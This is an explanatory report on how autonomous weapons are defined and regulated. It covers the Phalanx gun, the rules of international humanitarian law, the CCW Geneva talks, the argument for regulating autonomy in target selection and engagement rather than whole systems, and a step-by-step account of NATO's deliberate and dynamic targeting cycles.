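# Regulating autonomous weapons by their critical functions: autonomy in the targeting cycle

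## Autonomous weapons, the law that applies and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether such weapons need their own international rules. The talks take place mainly in Geneva under a United Nations arms treaty, where the weapons are usually called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Such weapons existed long before the talks, and one that navies have used since 1980 illustrates much of the debate.

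### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre rotary gun with its own radar. Warships carry it as a last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other weapons. The US Navy's public fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) lists what the gun does by itself, which is to search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and then assess whether it has killed them. An older US Department of Defense page, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, also lists ceasing fire. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this sequence runs without any action by an operator, and that more than twenty other states have adopted the gun.

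The gun is designed this way because a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, so a sailor who had to study each radar contact and then press a button would often be too late. Against such a target the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for roughly twenty seconds of shooting.

*Activation* is the moment a person launches a weapon or switches it on so that it can act on its own. On a ship, a crew member does this by putting the gun into automatic mode. The *target profile* is the stored set of features that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. For such a gun, this is roughly a radar contact with a certain speed and a course toward the ship. *Engagement* is the use of force against a target, here the burst of fire.

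The person who activates the gun therefore chooses a place, a time and a kind of target, but not the particular missile, and the gun fires later when an object that fits the profile triggers it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, considers this the defining feature of autonomous weapons. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* stresses that users will probably not know which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. This uncertainty matters little when the targets are missiles on the open sea, but far more when the weapon is over a town and is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles until its sensors find something to hit.

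### Automated, autonomous and the "loop"

Engineers often distinguish automated machines from autonomous ones. An automated machine follows a fixed sequence, so the same input produces the same response. An autonomous machine can determine a response in circumstances its designers did not specify. The Phalanx is automated in this sense, and Sari introduces it as an example of such a weapon.

The distinction between automated and autonomous weapons is hard to maintain in practice. The US Navy's fact sheet uses both "automatically" and "autonomously", within one paragraph, for nearly the same list of functions. The ICRC's definition does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon may be technically crude and need not use artificial intelligence (AI), and even a landmine qualifies, since the victim's weight sets it off. According to Sari, most published definitions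 likewise depend on the ability to select and engage targets without human intervention. By that standard, the Phalanx is both automated and autonomous. The engineers' distinction is still useful for judging how well a person can predict what a weapon will do. Someone can write down in advance how a machine with fixed rules will respond to a given radar signal, but this is harder, and sometimes impossible, with software that has learned its responses from data.

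A second vocabulary describes where the human stands. The "loop" is the run of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

A human is *in the loop* when the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen the target. The US Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous: once activated, it is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A human is *on the loop* when the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now work under such real-time supervision, and the crews of close-in guns like the Phalanx can cancel or suspend an attack. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody supervises the weapon or nobody could intervene in time, as with a landmine that soldiers have buried and left behind.

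These labels describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the hardware. RTX, which makes the Phalanx, explains in *Last line of defense* that the current version has control stations where operators can visually track and identify targets before engagement. An operator who uses the station to pick out a fast boat and order the gun to fire is in the loop, but the same operator is on the loop when watching the gun run its automatic sequence against a missile. The value of being on the loop depends on how much time the operator has to intervene. With three seconds to recognise a mistake and react, a supervisor can usually only switch the gun off before the next engagement.

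### The law that applies

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), applies to them as it does to any other weapon, and most of the debate is about three of its rules.

The principle of distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A ship's gunner may fire on an enemy missile boat but not on the civilian fishing boat next to it.

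Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, a captain must not fire on a patrol boat moored beside a crowded ferry if the expected deaths on the ferry outweigh the military advantage.

The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. For example, before putting a gun into automatic mode near an airport, an officer must find out what civilian aircraft are due and, where feasible, block the gun from firing in their direction.

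These rules bind states, other parties to a conflict (such as armed groups) and the individuals who fight, but not machines, which cannot hold a duty or answer for breaking one. The ICRC therefore concludes that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement, even when software performs some of the technical steps. Because an autonomous weapon selects its particular target after the last human act, the ICRC also wants the person who activates it to assess beforehand every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period of operation. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can complete that assessment before the weapon has found its target.

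How hard it is to use an autonomous weapon lawfully depends largely on its target. Under IHL, some objects, such as warships and incoming missiles, are military objectives by nature and remain lawful targets from one hour to the next. A school or a bridge becomes a military objective only through its use or intended purpose, and may cease to be one. People are harder still to target lawfully, because a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection at once. The Phalanx has drawn little legal controversy largely because its targets are military by nature and civilians are seldom nearby. The ICRC sees armed forces moving away from these conditions, towards swarms, AI in targeting and a broader range of targets and places, and Sari expects the same.

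Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the three rules in writing. Some military powers, including Türkiye, have not joined it. According to a United Nations transcript of the talks on 4 September 2026, Türkiye's delegate insisted that the obligations in the draft apply to each state only so far as that state has already accepted them. The ICRC holds that the core of the rules binds everyone anyway as customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states. So the disagreement in Geneva has been over whether IHL is enough, not whether it applies. Russia's delegates see no convincing case for further prohibitions and expect LAWS to reduce harm to civilians. The ICRC and Austria, among others, want a treaty that declares some of these weapons unacceptable and limits the use of the rest.

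### The Geneva talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike civilians and fighters alike. The convention provides a general framework, and its five protocols set the rules for particular weapons. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have long hoped for a sixth protocol to cover them.

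Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online record of the process, covers most of the steps so far:

- 2014: the CCW parties hold their first informal meeting of experts on LAWS.
- 2016: they set up a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts.
- 2019: they endorse a list of guiding principles, the first of which is that IHL applies in full.
- 2023: they instruct the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument".
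- 2024: the group's chair puts forward the first rolling text.
- 2026: the group adopts its final report in September, and in November the parties agree only to "elaborate" an instrument, the word "negotiate" having failed, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva.

Every party to the CCW may take part in the expert group, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. Most speakers are diplomats, accompanied by military and legal advisers. The parties gave the group ten days of meetings a year, normally in two one-week sessions, and told it to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging" its nature. That wording let states that wanted a treaty work on the same document as states that wanted at most a political declaration.

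The mandate, which the parties repeated in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), also required the group to work and adopt its report by consensus. Consensus here means only that no party objects, as Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, put it. Each party therefore holds what the political scientist Elvira Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, calls a de facto veto. This veto extends to procedure. At the annual CCW meeting in November 2024, Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless the others restricted observers' role, and the delegates ended up meeting informally, as Varella (2024) recounts in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

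Rosert argues that, for the convention as a whole, deciding by consensus is more habit than law. The delegates of 1980 adopted the CCW without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and their successors treated that as a precedent. In 1995 the UN's legal office advised that it was not a precedent and that the parties were free to choose another procedure. Rosert proposes a two-thirds majority as a fallback. Past negotiations support her complaint. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions could not get consensus in the CCW and made their treaties elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. But she grants that states are more likely to obey rules they have all accepted. A treaty made elsewhere could set stronger rules, but it would bind only the states that join it, and it might not cover the main military powers as weaker CCW rules would.

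The *rolling text* was the group's way of working under this constraint. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described its history to delegates in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He had compiled the first draft from proposals that states made in early 2024. Delegations then argued over it line by line, and he issued new versions as their positions changed. None of this was law, and any paragraph could still change until the end. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the reminder that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

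That version has five parts. The first describes what counts as a LAWS. The second confirms that IHL applies and places obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The third prohibits certain uses and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a deliberately flexible phrase for whatever human involvement a given weapon and setting require. It also lists measures such as limits on the types of targets, how long and how widely a weapon operates, and the number of engagements it may carry out by itself. The fourth part deals with testing, legal review and training, and the fifth with accountability.

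After a final week of bargaining, the text became the "elements" in the group's report. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Still, after more than a decade of talks, the states had agreed on a description of the weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's legal commentary on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, reports the description. It says that a LAWS is a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without intervention by a human operator. States still interpret "identifying", "selecting" and "engaging" differently.

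The description does not mention how intelligent the weapon is or what else it can do unaided. Yet the word "autonomous" suggests a property of the whole machine, which a weapon can have to a greater or lesser degree. The Phalanx has little autonomy in this sense, because the gun cannot move from its mount, sailors load it, and it performs only one task. A drone that takes off, crosses a continent through bad weather and lands without a pilot has a great deal. But if it cannot release a missile until a person has picked the target, the ICRC would not class it as an autonomous weapon, because navigating alone does not count. The drone is more autonomous overall, but the Phalanx does more of an attack without a person. This raises the question of whether rules should apply to a weapon's overall autonomy or to particular functions.

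## Why the test moved from the whole system to particular functions

When governments first discussed autonomous weapons, many looked for a threshold at which a whole machine becomes autonomous, so that rules could begin there. Nobody found a threshold that sorted existing weapons sensibly.

### Measuring the whole weapon

The most literal method is a ladder of levels. The US Department of Defense published one in 2011, and Hayir (2022), in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*, describes its four levels:

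1. Human operated: a person makes all the decisions.
2. Human delegated: the machine carries out some functions by itself once an operator switches them on.
3. Human supervised: the machine starts actions without a specific order, but only within tasks that a person has permitted.
4. Fully autonomous: a person gives the machine a goal and the machine takes all the steps to reach it, although people can still step in during an emergency.

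The Phalanx is hard to place on this ladder. A sailor switches on its automatic mode, which suggests level 2, but the gun then opens fire without a specific order, which suggests level 3. Level 3 would also suit the Triton, an unarmed US Navy surveillance drone. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017), the Triton can plan its own route once an operator has set the speed, altitude and mission. A rule that began at level 3 would therefore treat an unarmed aircraft and an automatic gun alike.

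Engineers have tried to improve on the ladder by scoring several things at once. One US framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, combines a machine's independence from humans with the complexity of its mission and the difficulty of its surroundings. The Phalanx would presumably score low on mission and surroundings, since it does one job against an open sky, and the low total would hide the fact that it fires without human approval. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, gave up on levels altogether. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, the first working paper of the SIPRI study, reports the board's view that defining levels wasted time and money and fed fears of machines without limits. The board argued that no weapon is fully autonomous, just as no sailor is, because people supervise every system to some degree.

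Britain instead defined autonomy by how much the machine understands. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a machine could choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. If a commander told it to keep a convoy safe, it would work out for itself what that required. Britain classed a machine as merely automated if it followed predefined rules to a predictable result.

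No weapon in service met the British standard. The Phalanx compares radar contacts with a profile, and a landmine responds to weight. Britain therefore held that LAWS "do not, and may never, exist", according to *Keeping Control* (2021), a report on the website of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Lundgren and Wood, in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), think the definition served a political aim because it let Britain reject autonomous weapons without giving anything up. In 2022 Britain replaced it with a less strict doctrine, which still says that the country has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop any.

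Other governments reached a similar result by excluding existing systems. Hayir reports that at the 2018 talks Italy excluded automated weapons that behave entirely predictably, Sweden excluded automated and remotely piloted systems, and France did much the same. The previous November, a Chinese delegate had remarked that some people in the room were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys. In *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*, a report from the April session, Pytlak (2018) found that the problem was unsolved and that a small group of states still believed autonomous weapons did not exist.

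Another kind of definition covers only weapons that operate without human involvement. France in 2016 described LAWS as weapons with no human supervision after activation, and China made the absence of human intervention throughout the task one of its five criteria. Read literally, this kind of definition covers a buried landmine but leaves out the Phalanx, because its crew is watching, and a loitering munition whose operator can call off the strike. A manufacturer could easily take a weapon outside the definition by adding a screen and a cancel button, even if the operator had only three seconds to press it.

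### "Critical functions"

In November 2012, before the Geneva talks began, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines autonomous weapons in order to decide which weapons need senior review. In the 2023 version, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" with no further action from an operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, calls this the most commonly cited definition.

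The directive's definition depends on whether a human intervenes in selecting and engaging targets, not on how intelligent the weapon is or whether it can move. It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the Phalanx qualifies even while a sailor watches it. SIPRI grouped the US wording with definitions based on the relationship between human and machine, whereas Lundgren and Wood grouped it with the ICRC's as the "standard view". Both readings are fair because the definition is about human intervention, but only in those two tasks, while the French definition depended on everything that happens after activation.

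The ICRC supplied the term "critical functions". Hayir recounts that at an expert meeting in March 2014, the ICRC described autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in the critical functions of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The same year, the UN's disarmament research institute argued that autonomy is a characteristic of functions rather than of systems in general. In 2016, the ICRC brought twenty states and fourteen independent experts to Versoix, Switzerland, to test the idea on existing weapons.

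In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of that meeting, selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Attacking means using force against it, or neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The ICRC explained that it had based the definition on the role of the human rather than the degree of autonomy. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, whether its makers call it "highly automated" or "fully autonomous", raises the same questions about whether it can do so within IHL, whether a court or another state can hold anyone responsible if something goes wrong, and whether it is ethically acceptable to leave the choice to a machine. In a statement to the Geneva talks, the ICRC added that autonomy in movement or navigation was irrelevant to the discussion.

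The ICRC wanted a definition broad enough to include weapons that armed forces already used lawfully, because how people control them might show where the limits should be. At that stage it was not proposing to ban everything the definition covered.

Boulanin put the general principle most bluntly when he wrote that calling a whole system autonomous is "imprecise, if not meaningless", because the nature of the machine's tasks is what matters. Switzerland built the same principle into a legal definition, which it submitted in 2016 and repeated in Geneva in April 2018. It described autonomous weapons as systems able to carry out "tasks governed by IHL" in place of a human, partly or fully, in the use of force. Under this definition, a machine's autonomy matters only if the machine has taken over something that the law requires of people. Switzerland mentioned the targeting cycle, the staged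 process by which armed forces find, approve and attack targets, but SIPRI notes that Switzerland did not want to limit the definition to that cycle.

Several other European governments adopted the functional approach during 2018, and Hayir collects their statements. Belgium wanted the group to define its debate more clearly by focusing on weapons with autonomous critical lethal functions and setting other functions aside. Estonia said autonomy relates to particular functions, not to the system as a whole. With Finland, it also argued that the line between automated and autonomous is blurred because both kinds of machine can be somewhat unpredictable. Norway included weapons with even "elements of autonomy" in their critical functions. Austria, Germany and Poland used the term "critical functions" to say where humans must keep control. Germany wanted this because it thought sufficient human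 control over these functions would preserve accountability.

Campaigners also wanted to avoid disrupting civilian uses of autonomy. Stop Killer Robots (2018) told the April session that a focus on selecting and engaging targets would do this. The same software may steer both a military drone and a crop-spraying drone, so a rule about autonomy in general could restrict both.

Russia was not persuaded, arguing in a 2018 working paper that attempts to set universal parameters for critical functions "can hardly give practical results" and that states should rely on their own standards. The United States also opposed new international standards, even though it defines autonomous weapons by their functions. A government could therefore accept a functional definition without committing itself to rules based on it.

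Russia and the United States did accept part of the reasoning. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), which the group adopted by consensus, acknowledges that a general threshold of autonomy would be difficult to define by technical criteria alone, because autonomy is a spectrum, people's understanding of it changes with technology, and the functions of one weapon can differ in how autonomous they are. The group had still not settled what to use instead. In March 2019, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), the chair was asking delegates whether autonomy is an attribute of the whole weapon or of its different tasks.

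### What SIPRI counted

If particular functions matter more than the overall degree of autonomy, it helps to know which ones military systems already perform by themselves. To find out, SIPRI had collected data on 381 systems by April 2017. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 had an unclear status. SIPRI sorted the autonomous functions into five areas, and a single system could have functions in several of them.

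| Area | What the machine does by itself | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Navigates, takes off and lands, follows a soldier or vehicle | 277 |
| Targeting | Identifies, tracks, ranks or selects targets, and sometimes attacks them | 154 |
| Intelligence | Gathers and processes other information, such as the location of gunfire | 56 |
| Interoperability | Works with other machines or with people, for example in a swarm | Fewer than intelligence |
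| Health management | Looks after itself, for example by recharging or detecting faults | Fewest |

Of the 154 systems with targeting functions, 50 advised a human, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could engage targets without a person's direct involvement. Most of these protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, and crews generally supervised them. SIPRI could not establish whether another 31 engaged targets by themselves. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems that passed on information about targets. All of these were unarmed except one, whose status was unknown.

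More than two-thirds of the systems SIPRI studied could move by themselves in some way, but it could confirm only about one in eight as able to attack by themselves. A definition based on general autonomy could therefore cover hundreds of systems in order to reach a few dozen, which is the best practical argument for looking at particular functions instead.

The true number of weapons able to attack by themselves was probably higher than 49, even in 2017. SIPRI surveyed twelve countries that it considered among the largest arms producers and relied on open sources, including company brochures and videos. It also left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because cataloguing them would have required a separate study.

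No later count on the same scale appears to exist. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) examines ten newer examples, too few to give a new total. It reports that the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel once led the field, and that producers in China, Russia, Türkiye and Eastern Europe have since become more prominent.

### Does the argument hold?

The case for a functional test has four steps:

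1. Most of what a weapon does automatically raises no special legal concern.
2. The concern lies in who chooses the target and applies the force.
3. A label for the whole weapon does not show who does these things.
4. The rules should therefore apply to the functions of choosing and attacking targets.

Refuelling, fault detection and landing seem to raise no special legal concern. SIPRI cites a study that found fewer accidents when machines handled take-off and landing than when people did so by remote control. Navigation is less straightforward. One speaker at Versoix described a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom to choose its route. It could harm civilians by driving through a village on the way.

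Hayir argues that mobility functions cannot be critical because autonomy in them would not cause a breach of IHL. The village robot example suggests that this claim is too strong. A defender of the functional test can reply, as some delegations did in Geneva, that existing law is adequate for functions other than selecting and engaging targets. That seems right for dangerous driving, but less so when movement affects the choice of target. If a loitering munition autonomously selects which district to search, that selection also determines which vehicles and people its sensors will detect, and the person who launched it knows less about what it might hit.

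Information-gathering causes a similar difficulty. SIPRI lists the detection of explosives under intelligence, but it also mentions an Israeli system that can carry out the whole process, from finding a bomb to destroying it. In such a machine, detecting the bomb and selecting the target are nearly the same act. Many functions raise no special concern, but a list of harmless functions would need exceptions for cases in which they determine what the weapon attacks.

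IHL strongly supports the idea that the concern lies in who chooses the target, since its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions all govern attacks. SIPRI's findings on sentry guns, the only weapons in its survey with recognition software designed to detect people, show the risk. The software could detect that a target was human but could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. One model, which Samsung had since retired, could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

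Yet the same test covers old defensive weapons that worry hardly anyone. Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks, uses radar to detect an incoming rocket-propelled grenade, calculates whether it will hit, and fires small metal balls at it. C-RAM, which defends military bases against rockets and mortar shells, also selects and attacks targets by itself. A speaker at Versoix explained that its computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out zones in which the weapon may fire. He knew of no reported incident of collateral damage in eleven years. Some participants concluded that a definition including such weapons was too broad for regulation.

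Hayir answers that defining a weapon is separate from judging whether it is lawful. The 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, which are still considered mines. Likewise, the Phalanx can be both autonomous and lawful. Hayir adds that excluding older systems would mean ignoring lessons from them, including an incident in which a US warship's Phalanx misidentified its target and fired on friendly forces. Another speaker at Versoix said that Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats.

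Lundgren and Wood take the complaint about breadth much further. They argue that "select and engage", taken literally, would cover a trained combat dog, or a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and posts propaganda at them. It might also exclude a temporarily broken weapon, because that weapon cannot select anything. They would limit the definition to "machine-based" weapons and add the words "if properly functioning". The dog and the chatbot are not serious problems, because negotiators of a treaty on conventional weapons would hardly read "engage" so loosely. Lundgren and Wood are more persuasive on their main point, that one definition covers weapons with very different uses and risks, so it can support a few basic norms but not one detailed rule for everything. They propose keeping a broad base definition and adding further terms for each purpose.

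Under the functional test, a machine's choice of target is a good reason to examine a weapon but not enough to condemn it. Whether the weapon is acceptable also depends heavily on what it attacks and where.

The claim that holds up best is that a label for the whole system does not show who chooses the target. For example, a self-flying drone like the one described earlier might release a missile only when an operator has looked at a particular target and given the order. A soldier might steer a small armoured vehicle continuously by radio, but once the soldier switches on its gun, the gun finds and shoots whatever matches its target profile.

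On a ladder of levels the drone would rank well above the vehicle, which cannot drive itself. A rule that applied only from a high level of autonomy upwards would therefore restrict the drone but not the vehicle. Britain's 2017 definition and France's would probably cover neither, since a person is involved with both machines throughout. Only the functional test would cover the vehicle, because no person has decided on the particular target. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records the same point from the Geneva talks, that a machine with limited autonomy overall may still perform its critical functions largely by itself, and that a very autonomous one may leave them entirely to people.

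The driver of the vehicle does have some control, and can keep the gun away from villagers by staying out of their village. The drone's operator sees only what the drone has filmed. But if the gun misidentifies a farmer with a shovel as a fighter with a rifle, the driver may not find out until it fires, whereas the drone's operator has at least had a chance to notice the shovel.

Classifying weapons by function is harder when one weapon can work in several ways, as with Kargu, a Turkish loitering munition. Its maker, STM, states on its website that an operator carries out every precision strike, but Hayir found an STM video that advertises both manual and autonomous modes. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Kargu had made a fully autonomous attack in Libya, which remains in dispute. Hayir considers the dispute irrelevant to the classification and counts Kargu as an autonomous weapon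 because it *can* recognise and engage targets by itself. Directive 3000.09 also uses the word "can". Defining weapons by what they can do prevents a government from escaping a rule by promising to leave a mode switched off, but it may also cover weapons that soldiers nearly always control by hand.

Ukrainian manufacturers have made such mixed weapons common. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper that distinguishes military uses of AI, describes a "Last Mile module" from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that keeps a drone on course for its target when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. If the pilot chose the target before losing contact, a person selected it and the machine only completed the attack. The paper therefore says that such drones will often not be properly autonomous weapons, although they keep the capability in reserve. A functional test depends only on who picked the target, so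 it avoids the need for a label for the whole drone that would have to change in mid-flight.

Moving from these premises to rules about critical functions requires knowing which functions are critical. Hayir observes that states had increasingly accepted the term without examining it. She proposes that a function is critical when autonomy in it makes a violation of IHL substantially more likely. By that standard, targeting functions are always critical, and mobility and health management are not. Intelligence functions are sometimes critical, depending on how closely they are tied to an attack. She does not yet count interoperability as critical in its own right, though she expects this could change if cooperating machines begin to solve problems in ways people cannot follow.

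Others define critical functions differently. Boulanin reported that experts sometimes apply the term to battlefield intelligence as well as the use of force, while the ICRC applies it to selecting and attacking targets. They are considering much the same machines, so the disagreement is about judgement rather than engineering. Calling a function critical means judging how much legal or moral risk is tolerable. Hayir's standard still requires that judgement, because she gives no measure of when a violation becomes "substantially" more likely.

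The argument for focusing on critical functions can also be circular. If "critical" simply means "likely to cause violations of IHL", then the legal concern lies in the critical functions by definition. The ICRC mostly avoids this by naming the functions first and then giving reasons for worrying about them. Someone who disagrees can dispute the reasons or argue that navigation belongs on the list.

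In 2018 Poland asked whether states wanted to define autonomous weapons in order to ban them, or wanted a broad definition from which they could work out how much human control each function needs. A government that wants a ban has good reason to keep the definition narrow and the list of critical functions short, since it would otherwise ban its own ships' defences. A government with the second aim can include the Phalanx, because the only result would be that states examine how the crew controls the gun.

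## The targeting cycle step by step

Most of the work on a planned attack happens long before anyone fires. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021) describes how the alliance's headquarters do this work. It defines joint targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a suitable response to each. A target can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual, and the response may be a bomb or a non-lethal action such as a cyber operation. Calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, so someone must still assess that before any engagement.

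The doctrine is guidance, and member states keep their own rules. The United States recorded ten reservations to it. The doctrine does not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, so a soldier under fire can shoot back without first following the targeting procedure. A Phalanx firing at an incoming missile would presumably be exempt for the same reason.

Targeting is either deliberate or dynamic. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule an attack or keep one ready. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear too late to include in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours.

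In a hypothetical case, a NATO force is defending an ally, and the enemy has hidden a lorry-mounted rocket launcher in a barn outside a village. Before attacking the launcher, the force has to gather information about it, judge whether the law permits an attack, and decide whether, when and how to strike.

### The six phases of deliberate targeting

Phase 1 sets the commander's intent, objectives and guidance, and begins before anyone has found the launcher. The North Atlantic Council, where all NATO members sit, approves *target sets*, broad groups such as missiles, air defences or electric power. It also authorises a level of collateral damage for the operation. NATO's supreme commander in Europe passes these limits to the commander of the joint task force (the "force commander" below), who runs the operation. In the example, the Council chooses a category, missiles, so launchers may become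 targets.

Phase 2, target development, begins with gathering information. Satellite pictures show heavy wheel tracks leading to the barn, and an informant in the village reports a launcher inside. Analysts open an electronic folder and record what the object is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. They then estimate how its loss would affect the enemy and how the enemy might make up for it. Intelligence staff also run a quality control check on the accuracy of the supporting intelligence. They coordinate this check at least one level of command above the task force, so people outside the team that found the barn examine the evidence. If the folder passes, the launcher goes on the candidate target list.

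The launcher then goes before the Target Validation Board. The force commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board checks that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources are credible. This step is mainly a legal judgment. The launcher is a military objective by nature, and the barn has become one through its use. The board validates the launcher and places it on the joint target list.

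| List | What it holds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate target list | Possible targets that nobody has validated yet | Nations, component commands (air, land, sea and so on) and other bodies submit them |
| Joint target list | Validated targets waiting for a place in the attack plan | The Target Validation Board |
| Restricted target list | Valid targets with limits on when or how to attack them | The force commander or a higher authority; only the authority that set a limit can lift it |
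| No-strike list | Objects that law or policy protects, such as working hospitals | The North Atlantic Council designates them; the force commander normally keeps the list |
| Joint prioritised target list | Ranked targets for a set period | The force commander approves it, and it then serves as a formal order to attack |
| Prioritised target list | One component command's share of the joint list | The force commander allocates the targets |

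Allies can agree on every fact about an object and still disagree about which list it belongs on and whether they may attack it. Suppose the enemy had set up a command post inside the village hospital. According to NATO, a force may attack something on the no-strike list only if its protected function has ended, so a hospital that still treats patients keeps its protected status. The United States rejects this wording because it holds that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that the NATO rule would let an enemy shield a military objective by placing it alongside a protected object.

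In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists work out how to attack. They measure the barn's exact coordinates, compare weapons and estimate the damage to a farmhouse 90 metres away. They find that a large bomb would probably wreck the farmhouse and a small one probably would not. This work informs the choice of weapon. NATO uses the American method for estimating collateral damage and depends on its members for much of the software and weapons data. At the end of the phase, the launcher appears on a draft of the joint prioritised list.

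In Phase 4 the force commander ranks the targets and gives final approval. This requires legal judgment as well as choice, because even if the estimated harm falls within the level the Council authorised, the commander must decide whether it would be excessive for this particular target. Politically sensitive targets go to the supreme commander or the Council, and each member state can refuse to let its forces take part. Nobody objects to the launcher, and the commander assigns it to the air component.

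Phase 5 covers mission planning and execution. The air component puts the launcher in its orders, and a crew takes off. Before releasing the bomb, they need *positive identification*, which NATO defines as recognizing an object from its observed characteristics with "reasonable certainty" that it is a valid military objective. This covers both what the object does and where it is. The barn doors are open, and the crew's camera shows launch tubes inside. The crew have now gathered the last piece of information, and they are also applying a legal standard to what they see. If they had seen a combine harvester instead, they would have had to call off the attack.

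In phase 6, assessment, staff gather information for the next decision. Pictures taken the following morning show a burnt barn and drag marks but no wreck. Staff check for civilian casualties, conclude that the enemy has towed the launcher away, and recommend attacking it again when someone finds it.

### The dynamic cycle

Two days later, a drone detects a long vehicle leaving a wood. The air component has no time for boards and folders, so it uses a faster sequence.

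| Step | What happens to the launcher | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The drone detects the vehicle, and staff decide whether it justifies departing from the plan | Gathering information, then choosing |
| Fix | A second sensor shows launch tubes and gives a precise location; staff estimate how long the opportunity will last | Gathering information |
| Track | The drone follows the vehicle so that nobody confuses it with another, and watches for civilians | Gathering information |
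| Target | Staff check the rules of engagement and the likely civilian harm and pick an aircraft; a commander approves the attack | Judging law and choosing |
| Engage | The aircraft fires while staff monitor the launcher and its surroundings | Carrying out the choice |
| Exploit | Troops follow the launcher's route back to a store of rockets | Gathering information, then choosing what to do about the store |
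| Assess | Staff study the damage and recommend whether to strike again | Gathering information, then choosing |

The sequence involves the same kinds of work as the deliberate cycle, but often only a few people do it, and quickly. Sari points out that positive identification also changes. In a deliberate attack it is a separate check near the end, whereas in a dynamic attack the drone operators maintain it by keeping the launcher continuously in sight. If the launcher drives into a tunnel and two similar vehicles come out, the operators have to identify it again.

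The person who approves the attack needs *target engagement authority*, which senior commanders can delegate. NATO's sample table for urgent targets includes a target similar to the invented launcher, a vehicle carrying a loaded Scud missile. In the table, only the force commander can approve an attack on this vehicle, which ranks above every planned target. Forces are to attack it immediately if it is in range of NATO troops or important infrastructure. A component commander can approve an attack on a dangerous anti-aircraft missile listed in the same table.

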